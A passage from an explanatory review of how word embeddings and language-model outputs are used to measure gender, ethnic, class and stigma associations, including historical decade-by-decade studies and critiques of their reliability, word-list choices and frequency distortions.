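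Joseph and Morgan also tested individual beliefs. For each identity, they took the other identities that people had clearly placed above or below it and counted how many the vectors put on the same side. For the gender of occupations, where the ratings came from the same source that Garg and colleagues used, the vectors matched people's ratings in 82.1% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. A correlation of 0.81 would give about 80%, so the two studies agree well, although Joseph and Morgan counted only the best measure for each dimension.

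Accuracy was almost perfect for the most extreme beliefs but much lower near the middle. Vectors therefore reliably place *nurse* and *carpenter* at opposite ends of the gender scale, but they are less reliable for showing which of two fairly balanced occupations people think of as more female.

### Employment and ratings in language models

Recent studies have made similar comparisons using text written by large language models instead of word vectors. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten models to begin a story about a character with a given occupation, including the character's full name. Each model wrote 75 stories for each of 106 occupations, and the researchers inferred each character's gender from the name. They ranked the occupations by the share of male characters and compared the ranking with US employment figures and with stereotype ratings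 published in 2003.

In all ten models, the order of occupations was closer to people's ratings than to employment figures. The measure was Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It averaged 0.65 for the ratings and 0.56 for employment, so about 82% and 78% of pairs were in the same order (ignoring ties). The difference is consistent but small. Employment was also at a disadvantage because the official statistics combine some jobs that people rated separately, such as writers and authors, and a shared figure cannot predict which of two jobs a model will score as more male.

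The overall share of women in the models' stories matched neither employment figures nor popular stereotypes. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only five. Chen and colleagues suggest that the developers' later training shifted the models toward women, because GPT-2 XL, an older model without such training, wrote about men in 82% of its stories. But GPT-2 XL also differs from the newer models in size and training text.

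Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, compared four versions of one model, OLMo 3, saved at successive stages of training. After accounting for occupation and other factors, the odds that a character was female were 3.14 times as high in the final version as in the first. At that ratio, an occupation whose characters were half women in the first version would have about 76% women in the final one. The first version received a different kind of prompt, which may account for some of the change. But even the first version made characters female more often than employment figures would suggest for nearly all of 84 occupations, so later training can't fully explain the overrepresentation of women. In all four versions, carpenters were much less likely than secretaries to be women.

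*Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) compares model-generated fictional workers in 41 occupations with US employment figures. It finds that models exaggerate the gender imbalance in both male-dominated and female-dominated jobs. Stereotyping could cause this, but so could a tendency to pick the likeliest option. If a model correctly estimates that 70% of workers in a job are women but always picks the likelier gender, all its fictional workers in that job will be women.

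Researchers can look for the source of such exaggeration by comparing a model with its training text. *How far can bias go?* (2024) counts the gendered words that appear in the same sentences as 220 occupation terms in Dolma, the text used to train an earlier OLMo model. According to Gadhia and colleagues' summary, the model's output amplified the gender imbalances in the text. Later training somewhat reduced the imbalances in its output but left the occupational stereotypes in place.

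## Can embeddings of old texts recover past attitudes?

Earlier generations left books but no IAT results, so researchers have used embeddings of old texts, as Caliskan and colleagues suggested, to look for past associations involving occupations, personality traits, social class and dozens of stigmatised groups. Some of the changes they found in the vectors match known historical changes, but it is harder to show that they match changes in what people felt.

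### One embedding per decade

Researchers usually sort texts by publication date and train a separate embedding on each decade. Garg and colleagues used nine sets of vectors, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, which William Hamilton and colleagues had trained on Google Books and the Corpus of Historical American English. Each word has nine vectors, each reflecting only how writers used it in one decade.

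Vectors from different decades can't be compared directly. Training starts from arbitrary numbers, so the first number in a 1910s vector has no relation to the first number in a 1990s vector. Suppose *rose* is (3, 4) and *tulip* is (4, 3) in one decade. In the next decade writers use both words exactly as before, but training produces the same arrangement rotated by 90 degrees, so *rose* is (−4, 3) and *tulip* is (−3, 4). The cosine between the old *rose* and the new *rose* is zero, as if they were unrelated words. But the cosine between *rose* and *tulip* is 0.96 in both decades, because rotating all the vectors together doesn't change the angles or distances between them.

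Association tests use only those angles or distances, so a researcher can run the test within each decade and compare the scores without first rotating the decades' embeddings into alignment. This removes one source of error, but the scores can still differ for reasons unrelated to attitudes, such as one decade having less text or more scientific books.

### Occupations and the census

Garg and colleagues compared the gender scores of occupation words in each decade with US census figures for the share of women in those jobs. The table gives the r² for word2vec vectors and singular value decomposition (SVD) vectors trained on the same texts. The last column is the score that the word2vec regression predicts for a job with equal numbers of men and women. A negative score means the job is closer to the male words.

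| Decade | r², word2vec | r², SVD | Score of an evenly balanced job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1910s | 0.233 | 0.252 | −0.042 |
| 1920s | 0.224 | 0.200 | −0.045 |
| 1930s | 0.287 | 0.277 | −0.031 |
| 1940s | 0.205 | 0.306 | −0.036 |
| 1950s | 0.210 | 0.317 | −0.049 |
| 1960s | 0.282 | 0.316 | −0.043 |
| 1970s | 0.183 | 0.370 | −0.034 |
| 1980s | 0.257 | 0.307 | −0.034 |
| 1990s | 0.123 | 0.284 | −0.028 |

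The link is statistically significant in every decade, so text from the 1910s contains information about who did which job in the 1910s. It is weaker than in the modern Google News vectors, where the correlation is 0.71. The historical correlations with word2vec range from 0.35 to 0.54. The 1990s have the lowest r² with word2vec but not with SVD. Both methods use the same texts, so at least some of the variation between decades comes from the method.

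From the 1950s to the 1990s, the average score across occupations moved steadily towards the female words while women's share of the jobs rose. Garg and colleagues take this as evidence that the vectors track social change. They also argue that a given score corresponds to roughly the same share of women in any decade, because a single regression for all decades fits the data nearly as well (r² of 0.236) as one with an extra term for each decade (0.298).

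In a regression in the appendix by Garg and colleagues, a job with a fixed gender balance scored 0.023 closer to the female words in the 1990s than in the 1950s. Each percentage point added to women's share minus men's share moves the score about 0.00024 in the same direction. The shift between the decades is therefore as large as the regression would predict for a job that went from 10% women to about 58%. Even if the average gap between men's and women's shares had narrowed by 40 points, that would explain a change of less than 0.01, so most of the movement in the average score must have some other cause.

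The unexplained shift could have occurred because stereotypes weakened faster than employment changed. It could also come from the offset that the relative norm difference produces when the average male and female vectors differ in length. For a word at right angles to both, lengths of 0.74 and 0.78 give an offset of 0.024, which is about the size of the shift. Garg and colleagues checked that the words in each group list were about as varied in every decade, but quite a small change in that variation would be enough to produce the shift. The correlations within each decade are better evidence than the trend in the average, because an offset barely affects them and the trend has only nine points.

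### Surveys from the past

Garg and colleagues used old surveys to measure attitudes rather than employment. In studies published in 1977 and 1990, participants had rated how strongly they associated 300 adjectives, such as *headstrong* and *fickle*, with men or women. For the 230 adjectives common enough in the historical texts, the ratings correlated weakly with the embedding scores from the matching decade. The paper reports an r² of at least 0.095 for both surveys, but a table in its appendix gives 0.062 for one of them, so the correlations are about 0.25 to 0.31. The correlations for the SVD vectors were slightly higher, at 0.34 and 0.36.

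For ethnic stereotypes, Garg and colleagues used the Princeton surveys of 1933, 1951 and 1969, in which undergraduates chose the traits they considered typical of ten groups. A trait's score is the percentage of students who chose it. The researchers compared the scores for Chinese people with how close each trait was to a list of Chinese last names in embeddings of text from the same decade. Across 35 scores, r² was 0.146.

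They then tested whether changes in the surveys matched changes in the text. For each trait, they subtracted the 1933 score from the 1969 score and did the same with the vectors. This time r² was 0.472, which looks like strong evidence that embeddings can track changes in attitude.

This result rests on 12 adjectives, including *sly*, *industrious* and *superstitious*. An r² of 0.472 is a correlation of 0.69, and with 12 points the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.90, or from 0.03 to 0.82 in r². The residuals are also strongly skewed, so at least one adjective probably lies far from the line, and the p-value of 0.014 was calculated assuming that none does. Changes might plausibly match better than levels, because subtraction removes whatever makes a particular word always score high or low. But the intervals for the two results overlap too much to tell whether they do.

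Even a perfect match would be between two narrow groups, since neither Princeton undergraduates in 1933 nor the people whose books ended up in university libraries were representative of the American public.

### The women's movement and other turning points

Garg and colleagues also looked for sudden changes in how women were portrayed. They scored a longer list of adjectives by gender in each decade and correlated the scores for every pair of decades. If portrayals changed sharply between two decades, the correlations on either side of the break should differ more than usual. Using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers have the same distribution, they found the largest break between the 1960s and the 1970s (p < 0.0001), which they connect with the women's movement.

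The timing of the largest break depends on which vectors and words are used. With SVD vectors, the largest break for adjectives comes a decade later, between the 1970s and the 1980s, and six of the eight transitions are significant at the 0.05 level. With word2vec vectors and occupations, it comes between the 1980s and the 1990s. The p-values are also hard to trust because each test compares seven differences between correlations with 49 others, and these differences are far from independent, since they all come from the same 36 correlations.

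A similar test with Asian last names found breaks between the 1950s and 1960s and between the 1970s and 1980s. Garg and colleagues link the first to the Immigration and Nationality Act of 1965, which led to a sharp increase in Asian immigration. But a law passed halfway through the 1960s should mostly affect what people wrote in the 1970s, and there was no significant break between the 1960s and 1970s (p = 0.30). Garg and colleagues used Hispanic names as a control because no single event dominates the history of Hispanic immigration. Yet these names show a break between the 1920s and 1930s with a p-value of 0.0016, lower than that of the first break for Asian names. This makes it less convincing to link the other breaks to particular events, since some event can be found to explain almost any date.

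*Hysterical*, for example, was among the five adjectives closest to the female words in the 1920s but was outside the top 100 by the 1990s, as it stopped being a diagnosis for women and became a general word. Garg and colleagues caution against reading much into any single word's rank, because the vectors are noisy.

They also found that words for competence, such as *logical* and *intelligent*, moved towards the female words by 0.005 per decade after 1960, while words for physical appearance showed no significant trend. But occupations with a fixed gender balance moved by about 0.006 per decade over the same period, so the shift in the competence words may not reflect a specific change in how writers described women's abilities. The appearance words moved by about 0.002 per decade, and their difference from the competence words is small enough to be chance.

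### Social class

In *The Geometry of Culture*, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2019) used embeddings of twentieth-century books to study how ideas about class fit together, more than where one group stood. That focus is more directly relevant to whether embeddings contain the organisation of people's concepts.

One method starts by subtracting the vector for a word such as *poor* from the vector for its opposite, *rich*. This gives a direction from poverty to wealth, and a word's position along it shows how affluent its associations are. *Banker* and *lawyer* fall towards the wealthy end, while *nanny* and *carpenter* fall towards the poor end. The calculation is similar to the one in WEAT, which also scores words along a line between two opposites.

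Kozlowski and colleagues made seven such lines, for affluence, employment, status, education, cultivation (refined taste), morality and gender, and measured the angles between them within each decade. A small angle between affluence and education means that words associated with wealth also tend to be associated with education. The seven lines form 21 pairs, and the pattern of their angles can be compared across decades without aligning the spaces.

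The pattern stayed stable through the century, with affluence and status lying between a cluster of education, cultivation and morality on one side and employment on the other. The words that marked a person as high or low class kept changing. The main exception to the stable pattern was education, which became closely tied to affluence independently of its link with cultivation. This is consistent with formal qualifications becoming much more important for getting a good job.

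Kozlowski and colleagues used surveys to check that words' positions on the lines matched widely shared associations. Such checks need survey data, which don't exist for most associations in most decades. The choice of words may also partly explain why the lines stayed stable while the markers changed. Common opposites such as *rich* and *poor*, whose meanings change little, define the lines, while the markers are more specific words that can go in and out of fashion. The exception for education is reassuring because it shows that the angles can move.

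### New words, old negativity

In most historical studies, researchers choose in advance which traits to look for. Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji (2022), in *Historical representations of social groups across 200 years of word embeddings*, instead ranked hundreds of traits and thousands of other words by how close they were to each of 14 groups, such as women, Irish people, the old and the poor. They subtracted each word's closeness to a contrasting group, so a trait had to be closer to *poor* than to *rich* to rank highly for the poor. Their vectors came from about 850 billion words of English-language books published between 1800 and 1999.

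On average, only 34% of a group's ten leading traits stayed on the list from one decade to the next. The valence of the leading traits was much steadier, with no significant trend over 200 years for nine of the 14 groups. Among the other five, the traits of the poor became less negative, while those of fat people, Native Americans, Asians and the young became less positive. The leading traits for Black people changed but remained negative, including *lonely* in 1800 and *untidy* in 1950.

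Some of the high turnover in the top ten is probably noise. Between the 1800s and the 1810s, the scores for the whole list of traits correlated at 0.82 on average. Even if the scores that decide the ranking correlated that well and followed a normal distribution, only about 46% of the top ten would be expected to stay in it. Those scores are also noisier because they are differences between two groups. By the 1990s, the trait scores for men and women correlated at 0.94, so the differences between them were small. The lists still contain real information, since chance alone would keep only about 2.5% of a top ten drawn from 400 traits.

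Survey answers changed while the valence stayed steady. Charlesworth and colleagues report that 75% of Princeton students in 1933 chose *lazy* as typical of Black Americans and 84% chose *superstitious*. By 2000–2007 these figures had fallen to 11% and 3%. Students may have become reluctant to admit to prejudice while books continued to show it. Alternatively, attitudes may have improved, and the average valence of ten words may be too crude a measure to detect the change.

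The results also depend on how the researchers represent a group. Charlesworth and colleagues used group labels and found that the traits associated with Asians became more negative. Garg and colleagues used last names, most of them Chinese, and found that *barbaric*, *monstrous* and *cruel* in the 1910s gave way to *passive*, *sensitive* and *hearty* in the 1990s. Their broader list of words for outsiders also moved steadily away from Asian names, except around the Second World War. Both studies used vectors from Hamilton's project, but their results suggest opposite answers to whether American writing about Asians became kinder.

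### Fifty-eight stigmatised groups

Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler (2024), in *Mechanisms upholding the persistence of stigma across 100 years of historical text*, extended the method to 58 stigmatised groups between 1900 and 2000. For each group in each decade, they averaged the valence of the ten closest traits from a list of 414. They adjusted the valence scores for the period, whereas the 2022 study used present-day ratings.

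The average slope over all 58 groups was −0.0030, with a 95% credible interval from −0.0042 to −0.0017. The interval excludes zero, so stereotypes became slightly more negative, but Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler treat the slope as null because it falls within the range of slopes they consider too small to matter. If the slope is per decade, it adds up to −0.03 over the century. The ten leading traits for homeless people in 1900 averaged −0.10, which made them the 18th most negative group. By comparison, a change of −0.03 is small but not obviously negligible.

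Thirty-three groups had no clear trend, and the other 25 all became more negative. Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler suggest that society keeps its total negativity constant partly by transferring it from one group to another. That would require some groups to become more positive as others became more negative, but none clearly did. The table of traits also gives reason to doubt that the vectors always represent the intended group.

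| Group | Some leading traits in 1900 | Some leading traits in 2000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HIV | spiritual, ethical, artistic, inventive | severe, patient, antisocial |
| Gay | spiteful, jolly, humorous, sentimental | lustful, bossy, opinionated |
| Blind | stupid, dull, superstitious | lustful, dull, spiteful, suave |

People with HIV had the steepest decline of all 58 groups, although HIV was unknown in 1900. This is most likely because the list of labels included *aids*, which then meant things that help. Similarly, *gay* then mostly meant cheerful. Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler controlled for changes in the labels' meanings for a subset of groups, and the average remained flat. That supports the overall result but doesn't make the slopes for groups such as these reliable.

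*Patient* has a similar problem. It is a leading trait in 2000 for people with cancer, HIV, diabetes and several other illnesses, surely because of the noun rather than the adjective. *Spiteful* is among the ten leading traits of 25 groups in 2000, including blind people, atheists, labourers and people with piercings, up from seven groups in 1900. *Suave* rises from no groups to 16 over the same period. It is hard to believe that English-speaking society came to see the blind, the homeless and members of gangs as suave. These are fairly rare words, and they may be close to many rare group labels in the embedding for technical reasons. If the same few words dominate the lists of unrelated groups, the average over 58 groups provides much less evidence than 58 independent results would.

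### From books to people

Garg and colleagues warn that texts from 1910 may not fully reflect popular attitudes of the time. Charlesworth and colleagues give more specific reasons. Authors came from a select class of society, and Google Books contains an estimated 4% to 6% of all books ever published. A manuscript can take years to reach print, libraries hold reprints, and a book from 1980 may describe how people thought in 1800. Most of these problems would make attitudes change more slowly in books than among people.

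Changes in the mix of books can also look like changes in attitudes. The share of scientific non-fiction in Google Books changed over the twentieth century, and more medical writing would bring *severe* and *patient* closer to the names of illnesses whatever people felt about the sick. Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler repeated their analysis with the Corpus of Historical American English, which keeps a steady balance of fiction and non-fiction, and reached the same conclusions. This is a useful check, although the corpus is less than 1% of the size of Google Books. A longer study of stereotypes, summarised in Kellogg Insight's *How have social stereotypes changed over the last century*, covers 115 years and draws on books, the *New York Times* and web pages. It too found that the surface changed while the underlying messages persisted. Web pages exist only for the most recent years, so researchers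 who combined these sources into one series would need to take care to separate a change in attitudes from a change of source.

Sometimes the use of a phrase changes without a change in attitudes. Durrheim and colleagues describe a study by Emma Rodman of 3,105 *New York Times* articles with *equality* in the headline. The vectors for *social* and *equality* moved apart between 1855 and 1955, and the shift followed the decline of *social equality* as a euphemism in writing about racial segregation. A reader who saw only the vectors might conclude that Americans had stopped caring about equality in social life.

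News coverage can also change the scores. Garg and colleagues trained vectors on *New York Times* articles from 1988 to 2005 and found that words for Islam moved closer to words for terrorism after the World Trade Center bombing of 1993 and again after September 11, 2001. Reporting on the attacks would produce this result even if no reader's opinion of Muslims had changed.

Association scores also don't show how often a group appears in print, since a group needs only enough mentions to get a vector. Writers can overlook a group without associating it with anything negative. PsyPost's *A 120 year timeline of literature reveals distinctive patterns of invisibility* describes a study that instead used word frequencies in Google Books to investigate whether writers overlooked Black women and Asian men.

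### How much change would appear by chance?

Two embeddings trained on different samples of text from the same decade would not give identical scores. To judge a historical trend, researchers therefore need to know how much scores vary when nothing has changed. One way to measure this is with a shuffled control. Researchers pool the texts from all decades, randomly divide them into artificial decades of the same sizes as the real ones, train a new embedding on each, and run the same tests. Every artificial decade contains the same mixture of old and new writing, so any trend or break must come from the training, the sampling or the amount of text.

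The amount of text is a particular worry because recent decades have much more of it. Random error in a vector pulls its cosines towards zero. If the error is as long as the true vector and at right angles to everything else, the combined vector is √2 times as long, and every cosine falls to 71% of its true value. A stable association could then seem to grow stronger over the century because the later vectors contain less error. In the texts that Garg and colleagues used, average counts rose over time for every list of words. A shuffled control with the same amount of text for each decade would show the same growth, which researchers could subtract.

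Jones and colleagues used a simpler baseline with the same decade-by-decade vectors in a *Sociological Science* paper on gender associations. They replaced the real concepts with lists of random words, measured the association between two such lists in each decade, and fitted a line to get the slope. They repeated this many times to see how steep a trend between meaningless concepts can be. This baseline keeps the real order of the decades, so it includes general drift in the language that shuffling would remove. However, random words don't belong together as *he*, *him* and *father* do, and the average of a coherent list may behave differently.

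Garg and colleagues report breaks without a baseline of this kind. Their test compares each of the eight transitions with the others, and one will always be the largest.

### Why do old books predict present attitudes?

In *Echoes of Culture*, word vectors from books spanning 200 years correlated strongly with the implicit attitudes of present-day Americans. If a measure of nineteenth-century attitudes predicts people's responses today, either the attitudes have lasted or the measure barely changes when attitudes do.

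The vectors can clearly change, since they tracked census figures, shifts in the use of *hysterical* and news about terrorism. Any insensitivity must be more specific, and it could come from valence, the pleasantness of a word. Vectors for every decade since 1800 match modern ratings of pleasantness, because words like *love* and *poison* have meant much the same throughout. A valence score may therefore mainly measure the part of a word's meaning that lasts.

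A correlation across topics is also a poor way to detect change. Suppose attitudes in 1850 differed from topic to topic with a standard deviation of 1, and each has since moved up or down at random with a standard deviation of 0.5. Attitudes then and now would still correlate at 1/√(1 + 0.25), or 0.89. A perfect record of 1850 attitudes would therefore predict today's attitudes very well, even though attitudes on individual topics had changed a good deal. If every attitude had moved by the same amount in the same direction, the correlation would be 1. The result is what one would expect whether the vectors recorded past attitudes accurately or recorded only what never changes.

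To separate the two, researchers could measure changes over time, as Garg and colleagues did with their 12 adjectives, but on many more topics. They would choose topics on which attitudes are known to have changed and check whether the vectors changed with them. IAT results offer suitable cases. Charlesworth and colleagues cite data from 2007 to 2020 in which biases about race and gender weakened while those about age and body weight changed little. But their book vectors end in 1999, a year after the first IAT study appeared, so researchers have almost no period with both kinds of data. With text from the past two decades, they could test whether the vectors follow implicit attitudes as they change or only reproduce the ones that stay the same.

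## How far do scores depend on word lists, training runs and word frequency?

In Garg and colleagues' historical study, words for competence moved towards the female words by only 0.005 per decade. A shift this small is meaningful only if the error in the scores is smaller. Error can come from the random numbers used to start training, from too little text, or from the researcher's choice of words and formula. Common words also tend to get different scores from rare ones, regardless of meaning. This distortion is the hardest to deal with because it pushes many scores in the same direction, so averaging does not cancel it.

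### Training the same model again

Two training runs on the same text produce different vectors because each starts from different random numbers. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, measured how much this changes gender scores. They trained 32 embeddings with word2vec and 32 with GloVe on each of three sets of text (Wikipedia articles, a Reddit forum about science and another about history). They then scored the words using 23 gender pairs such as *father* and *mother*.

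The intraclass correlation measures test-retest reliability. It is 1 if all 32 runs give identical scores and near 0 if differences between runs account for almost all the variation in scores. Most words and most gender pairs had values above 0.6. With word2vec and the Wikipedia text, only 0.01% of the 10,000 most common English words fell below 0.5. In the full vocabulary, which has many rarer words, the share was 0.1%.

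This error is easy to reduce by averaging scores over several training runs. If a single run has a reliability of 0.6, the average of ten runs has a reliability of about 0.94. A study that uses one ready-made embedding, as the 2017 paper by Caliskan and colleagues did, relies on a single run.

Du and colleagues also examined why some words have more reliable scores than others. The choice between GloVe and word2vec accounted for about 18% of the variation in reliability, and the choice of training text for only about 1%. Common words had more reliable scores than rare ones.

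### Too few examples in the text

Repeating the training can't reveal the error caused by having too few examples of a word, because every run uses the same text. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (Vallebueno, Manning and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to estimate this error for GloVe. After training, the method holds the vectors for the context words fixed. Each word's own vector is then the solution to a regression that predicts the logarithms of its co-occurrence counts. As in any regression, the size of the leftover errors and the number of data points give a margin of error, which is wider for rare words.

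They applied the method to twentieth-century text from the Corpus of Historical American English. The test of gender with career and family had a larger effect size than the tests of gender with mathematics and the arts or with science and the arts. The difference was significant for the mathematics test (p < 0.001) but not for the science test (p = 0.11). The ranking of the three gender stereotypes was therefore partly uncertain, even with the same embedding and published word lists.

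Vallebueno and colleagues also repeated Garg and colleagues' measure of how close Asian and White surnames are to words for outsiders, such as *devious* and *bizarre*. The score was higher for more common Asian surnames. They suggest this is because the most common surnames belong to historical figures such as Gandhi and Mao, who are not typical. Researchers often drop rare surnames because their vectors are noisy, but here this exaggerates the result.

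Garg and colleagues had reported that words for outsiders moved steadily away from Asian names. Vallebueno and colleagues found no significant trend when they computed the score separately for each decade of the Corpus of Historical American English. That corpus is much smaller than Google Books, so its wide margins of error could hide a real trend. But Garg and colleagues estimated their uncertainty by resampling the words on their lists, which does not account for a shortage of text. Vallebueno and colleagues recommend checking such trends for significance.

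### One pair of words or several

Researchers can define gender by *she* and *he*, *woman* and *man*, or any other such pair. An influential early paper, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), noted that individual pairs don't always behave as expected and combined several of them. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson, 2020) used ten pairs from that paper one at a time to score 320 professions in the Google News vectors.

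The pairs often gave conflicting results on whether a profession leaned male or female. For the difference between two cosines, which is WEAT's word score with one word in each attribute list, agreement between pairs was 0.45 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If male and female results were equally common, a kappa of 0.45 would mean that two pairs gave the same direction for just under three quarters of professions. All ten pairs gave the same direction for only about a quarter of professions.

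Small changes to a word had similar effects. When measured with *she* and *he*, *surgeon* was associated with men and *surgeons* with women. Average agreement between the singular and plural forms of professions was 0.46. Average agreement between lowercase and capitalised gender pairs was 0.42, but for *gal* and *guy* against *Gal* and *Guy* it was 0.03, almost no better than chance.

Zhang and colleagues then tried words whose gender is not in doubt, such as *lioness* and *rooster*. The average agreement between the scores and the correct gender was 0.42, which corresponds to a match for about 71% of the 26 animal names. Agreement was only 0.17 for personality traits that a 1974 inventory classed as desirable in men or in women, though that inventory may be out of date.

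These results reflect only the direction of a score, so even a small shift from slightly male to slightly female counts as a full disagreement. But in 69% of cases on average, switching pairs moved a profession's score by at least 0.053, one standard deviation of the gender scores of common words.

Averaging over several pairs makes scores much more consistent. If the scores from any two pairs correlated at 0.5, the average over eight pairs would correlate at about 0.89 with the average over eight other pairs. WEAT's gender tests use eight male and eight female words, so their scores should be much steadier than those from the single pairs in this experiment.

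Du and colleagues found evidence of this when they measured internal consistency, or how well the words in one list agree with each other. They used Cronbach's alpha:

α = t / (t − 1) × [ 1 − (sum of the variances of the t words' scores) / (variance of their total) ]

The total varies more when the scores for individual words rise and fall together, which makes alpha higher. Alpha was at least 0.7, the usual threshold for an acceptable measure, for most of the lists from the 2017 paper and for the set of 23 gender pairs.

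This is compatible with the disagreements between single pairs because alpha also rises with the number of items. If the items vary about equally, an average correlation of only 0.23 is enough for eight words to reach an alpha of 0.7, and only 0.09 is enough for 23 gender pairs. An acceptable alpha therefore means the average is fairly stable, even if the individual words agree poorly. Alpha also depends on the text. The mathematics words were highly consistent on the science forum, but on the history forum their alpha was low and varied widely with the embedding method and the formula.

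### Choosing words to get a result

A researcher could also choose words that give the desired answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared *door* with *curtain*. *Door* was the more male of the two when the attributes were *masculine* and *feminine*, but the more female when they were *man* and *woman*. They got a similar reversal for *bowtie* and *corsage*.

A test with one word in each list is unusually easy to manipulate, and reversing the result for 25 flowers and 25 insects would take far more effort. The example is still a reason to be cautious about tests with short lists, especially if the researcher saw the results before settling on the words.

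Researchers can end up with poor word lists without intending to. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 widely cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier bias research, and six borrowed lists from the social sciences. Some lists contained the stereotype under study, such as a list for ugliness that included *fat* and *wrinkled*. One list for domestic work included *mom* and *mum*, which would link housework to women by definition.

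Lists of surnames caused a different problem. One list for Black Americans and the matching list for White Americans both contained *Harris* and *Robinson*. Antoniak and Mimno measured how well an embedding separated paired lists on a scale from 0 to 1. This pair scored 0.05, while lists of career and family words scored 0.93.

To test whether the choice of word list could change a conclusion, they imagined a scholar asking whether reviews of romance novels portray women more negatively than reviews of history and biography. They measured how close each of six published lists of words for women was to a set of unpleasant words. The lists gave consistent results for the romance reviews but very different ones for history and biography, so the two genres looked the same with some lists and far apart with others.

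WEAT's permutation test does not account for the choice of words. It regroups only the words already on the lists, so a low p-value means the result would be unlikely if those words were grouped at random, but does not show whether another reasonable list would give a similar result.

### Choosing a formula

Du and colleagues compared three formulas for a word's gender score. The first is the difference between two cosines. The second, the relational inner product association (RIPA), measures how far a word's vector extends along the line between two gender words, without first scaling the vector to length 1. Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed RIPA as a replacement for WEAT. The third, the neighbourhood bias metric, counts how many of a word's 100 nearest neighbours lean male and how many lean female.

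Du and colleagues checked whether the three formulas agreed, for each individual word, about which of the 23 gender pairs gave high or low scores. Agreement was generally low. Across words, however, the formulas' scores correlated at between 0.84 and 0.92, which shows that the formulas rank words similarly.

Du and colleagues' agreement statistic also falls if the formulas use different scales. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the standard deviation was 0.053 for the cosine difference and 0.431 for the neighbourhood metric. With that difference in spread, even perfectly correlated scores would have an agreement of only 0.24 unless the researcher first converted them to a common scale. Du and colleagues say that normalised sizes should agree, but do not describe such a conversion. The low agreement is therefore weaker evidence against the measures than it first seems.

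Zhang and colleagues, who compared only directions, found agreement of 0.83 between the cosine difference and RIPA when both used the same gender pair. Agreement between different pairs was only 0.45, so for these two formulas the choice of words matters more than the choice of formula. The neighbourhood metric agreed less with both, at 0.48 and 0.49.

### How frequency gets into the scores

Ethayarajh and colleagues showed that a word's cosine can be higher with one attribute word than with another merely because the two attribute words differ in frequency. In word2vec and GloVe, the dot product of two vectors reflects how often the words co-occur, while the length of a vector depends on how common the word is. Cosine divides the dot product by both vectors' lengths. Suppose *door* has a dot product of 3 with both *man* and *woman*, so it has no gender association, and its vector has length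 5. If the vector for *man* has length 4 and the one for *woman* has length 3, the cosines are 3/20 = 0.15 and 3/15 = 0.20, and *door* would appear to be associated with *woman*.

Frequency also affects the directions of the vectors. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (Valentini, Sosa and colleagues, 2022) found that the two directions along which the vectors of Wikipedia words varied most both closely followed word frequency. In GloVe, words of similar frequency tended to be close together even when their meanings were unrelated.

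*Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions* (van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues, 2022) explains how word frequency can make a rare name look disliked. People use positive words more often than negative ones, so if rare words lie close to other rare words, they will on average lie closer to negative words than common words do. Names typical of a minority are usually rarer than names typical of the majority, so they end up closer to negative words even if nobody writes anything unkind about the people who have them.

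A small drift in scores with word frequency can produce a large WEAT effect size. Suppose a name's score falls by 0.02 for every tenfold drop in frequency, and the scores within each list have a standard deviation of 0.02. If the minority names are ten times rarer, frequency alone will produce an effect size of about 0.89. But the distortion requires a frequency imbalance between the target lists and also between the attribute lists. If the two target lists are equally common, frequency shifts both by about the same amount, and subtracting one list's mean score from the other's removes the shift.

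### Gender scores from shuffled text

A link between frequency and gender scores could also be genuine if writers use common words more often when writing about men. To test this, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2022), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, shuffled all the words in the 2021 English Wikipedia, about 1.7 billion. Shuffling keeps each word's frequency the same but destroys its contexts, so no word should still have a gender association.

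The scores still depended on frequency. With both GloVe and word2vec, more common words leaned more male, and the effect was large for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times. Rare words leaned female in GloVe and slightly male in word2vec. The researchers repeated the shuffle five times and averaged the results, so one unusual ordering can't explain the pattern.

The likely cause is that the male attribute words are more common than the female ones. In the original text, *he* occurs 11.8 million times and *she* 3.5 million. If vectors partly reflect frequency, common words will tend to be closer to *he*.

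The same researchers then tried a measure based on pointwise mutual information (PMI), which uses the counts directly:

PMI gender score of x = log [ p(x near female words) / p(x near male words) ]

Here p(x near female words) is the share of words near female words that are x. If *nurse* makes up 20 of every 100,000 words near female words and 5 of every 100,000 near male words, the ratio is 4. Tripling the text about men would triple both the occurrences of *nurse* near male words and the total number of words near them, so the ratio would stay the same.

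This measure showed no clear dependence on frequency in either the original or the shuffled text, although its scores leaned slightly male throughout. Its scores for rare words were noisy, and it misses associations between words that share contexts without occurring together. Researchers may therefore need longer word lists to capture the same concept.

Valentini, Sosa and colleagues checked whether the problem came from particular settings. They trained embeddings on shuffled text with 78 combinations of method and settings, using GloVe, word2vec and the related method FastText. Similarity between words depended on frequency in all 78 combinations.

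They also changed how often one word appeared in otherwise normal text. They deleted random sentences containing *he* to cut its count from about 12 million to 1 million, 100,000 and finally 10,000, while *she* stayed at more than 3 million. The remaining sentences used *he* in the same ways as before, so the gender scores of other words should have stayed roughly the same. But in GloVe, *war* and *battle* became more female than *hostess*, while *lioness* could score as more male than *wrestler*. Experiments with *african* and *european*, and with *rich* and *poor*, gave similar results.

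A drop from 12 million to 10,000 is far more extreme than the imbalance in most word lists. The experiment shows that frequency can reverse a result, but it doesn't show that any published result has been reversed this way.

### Racial bias in 214 metropolitan areas

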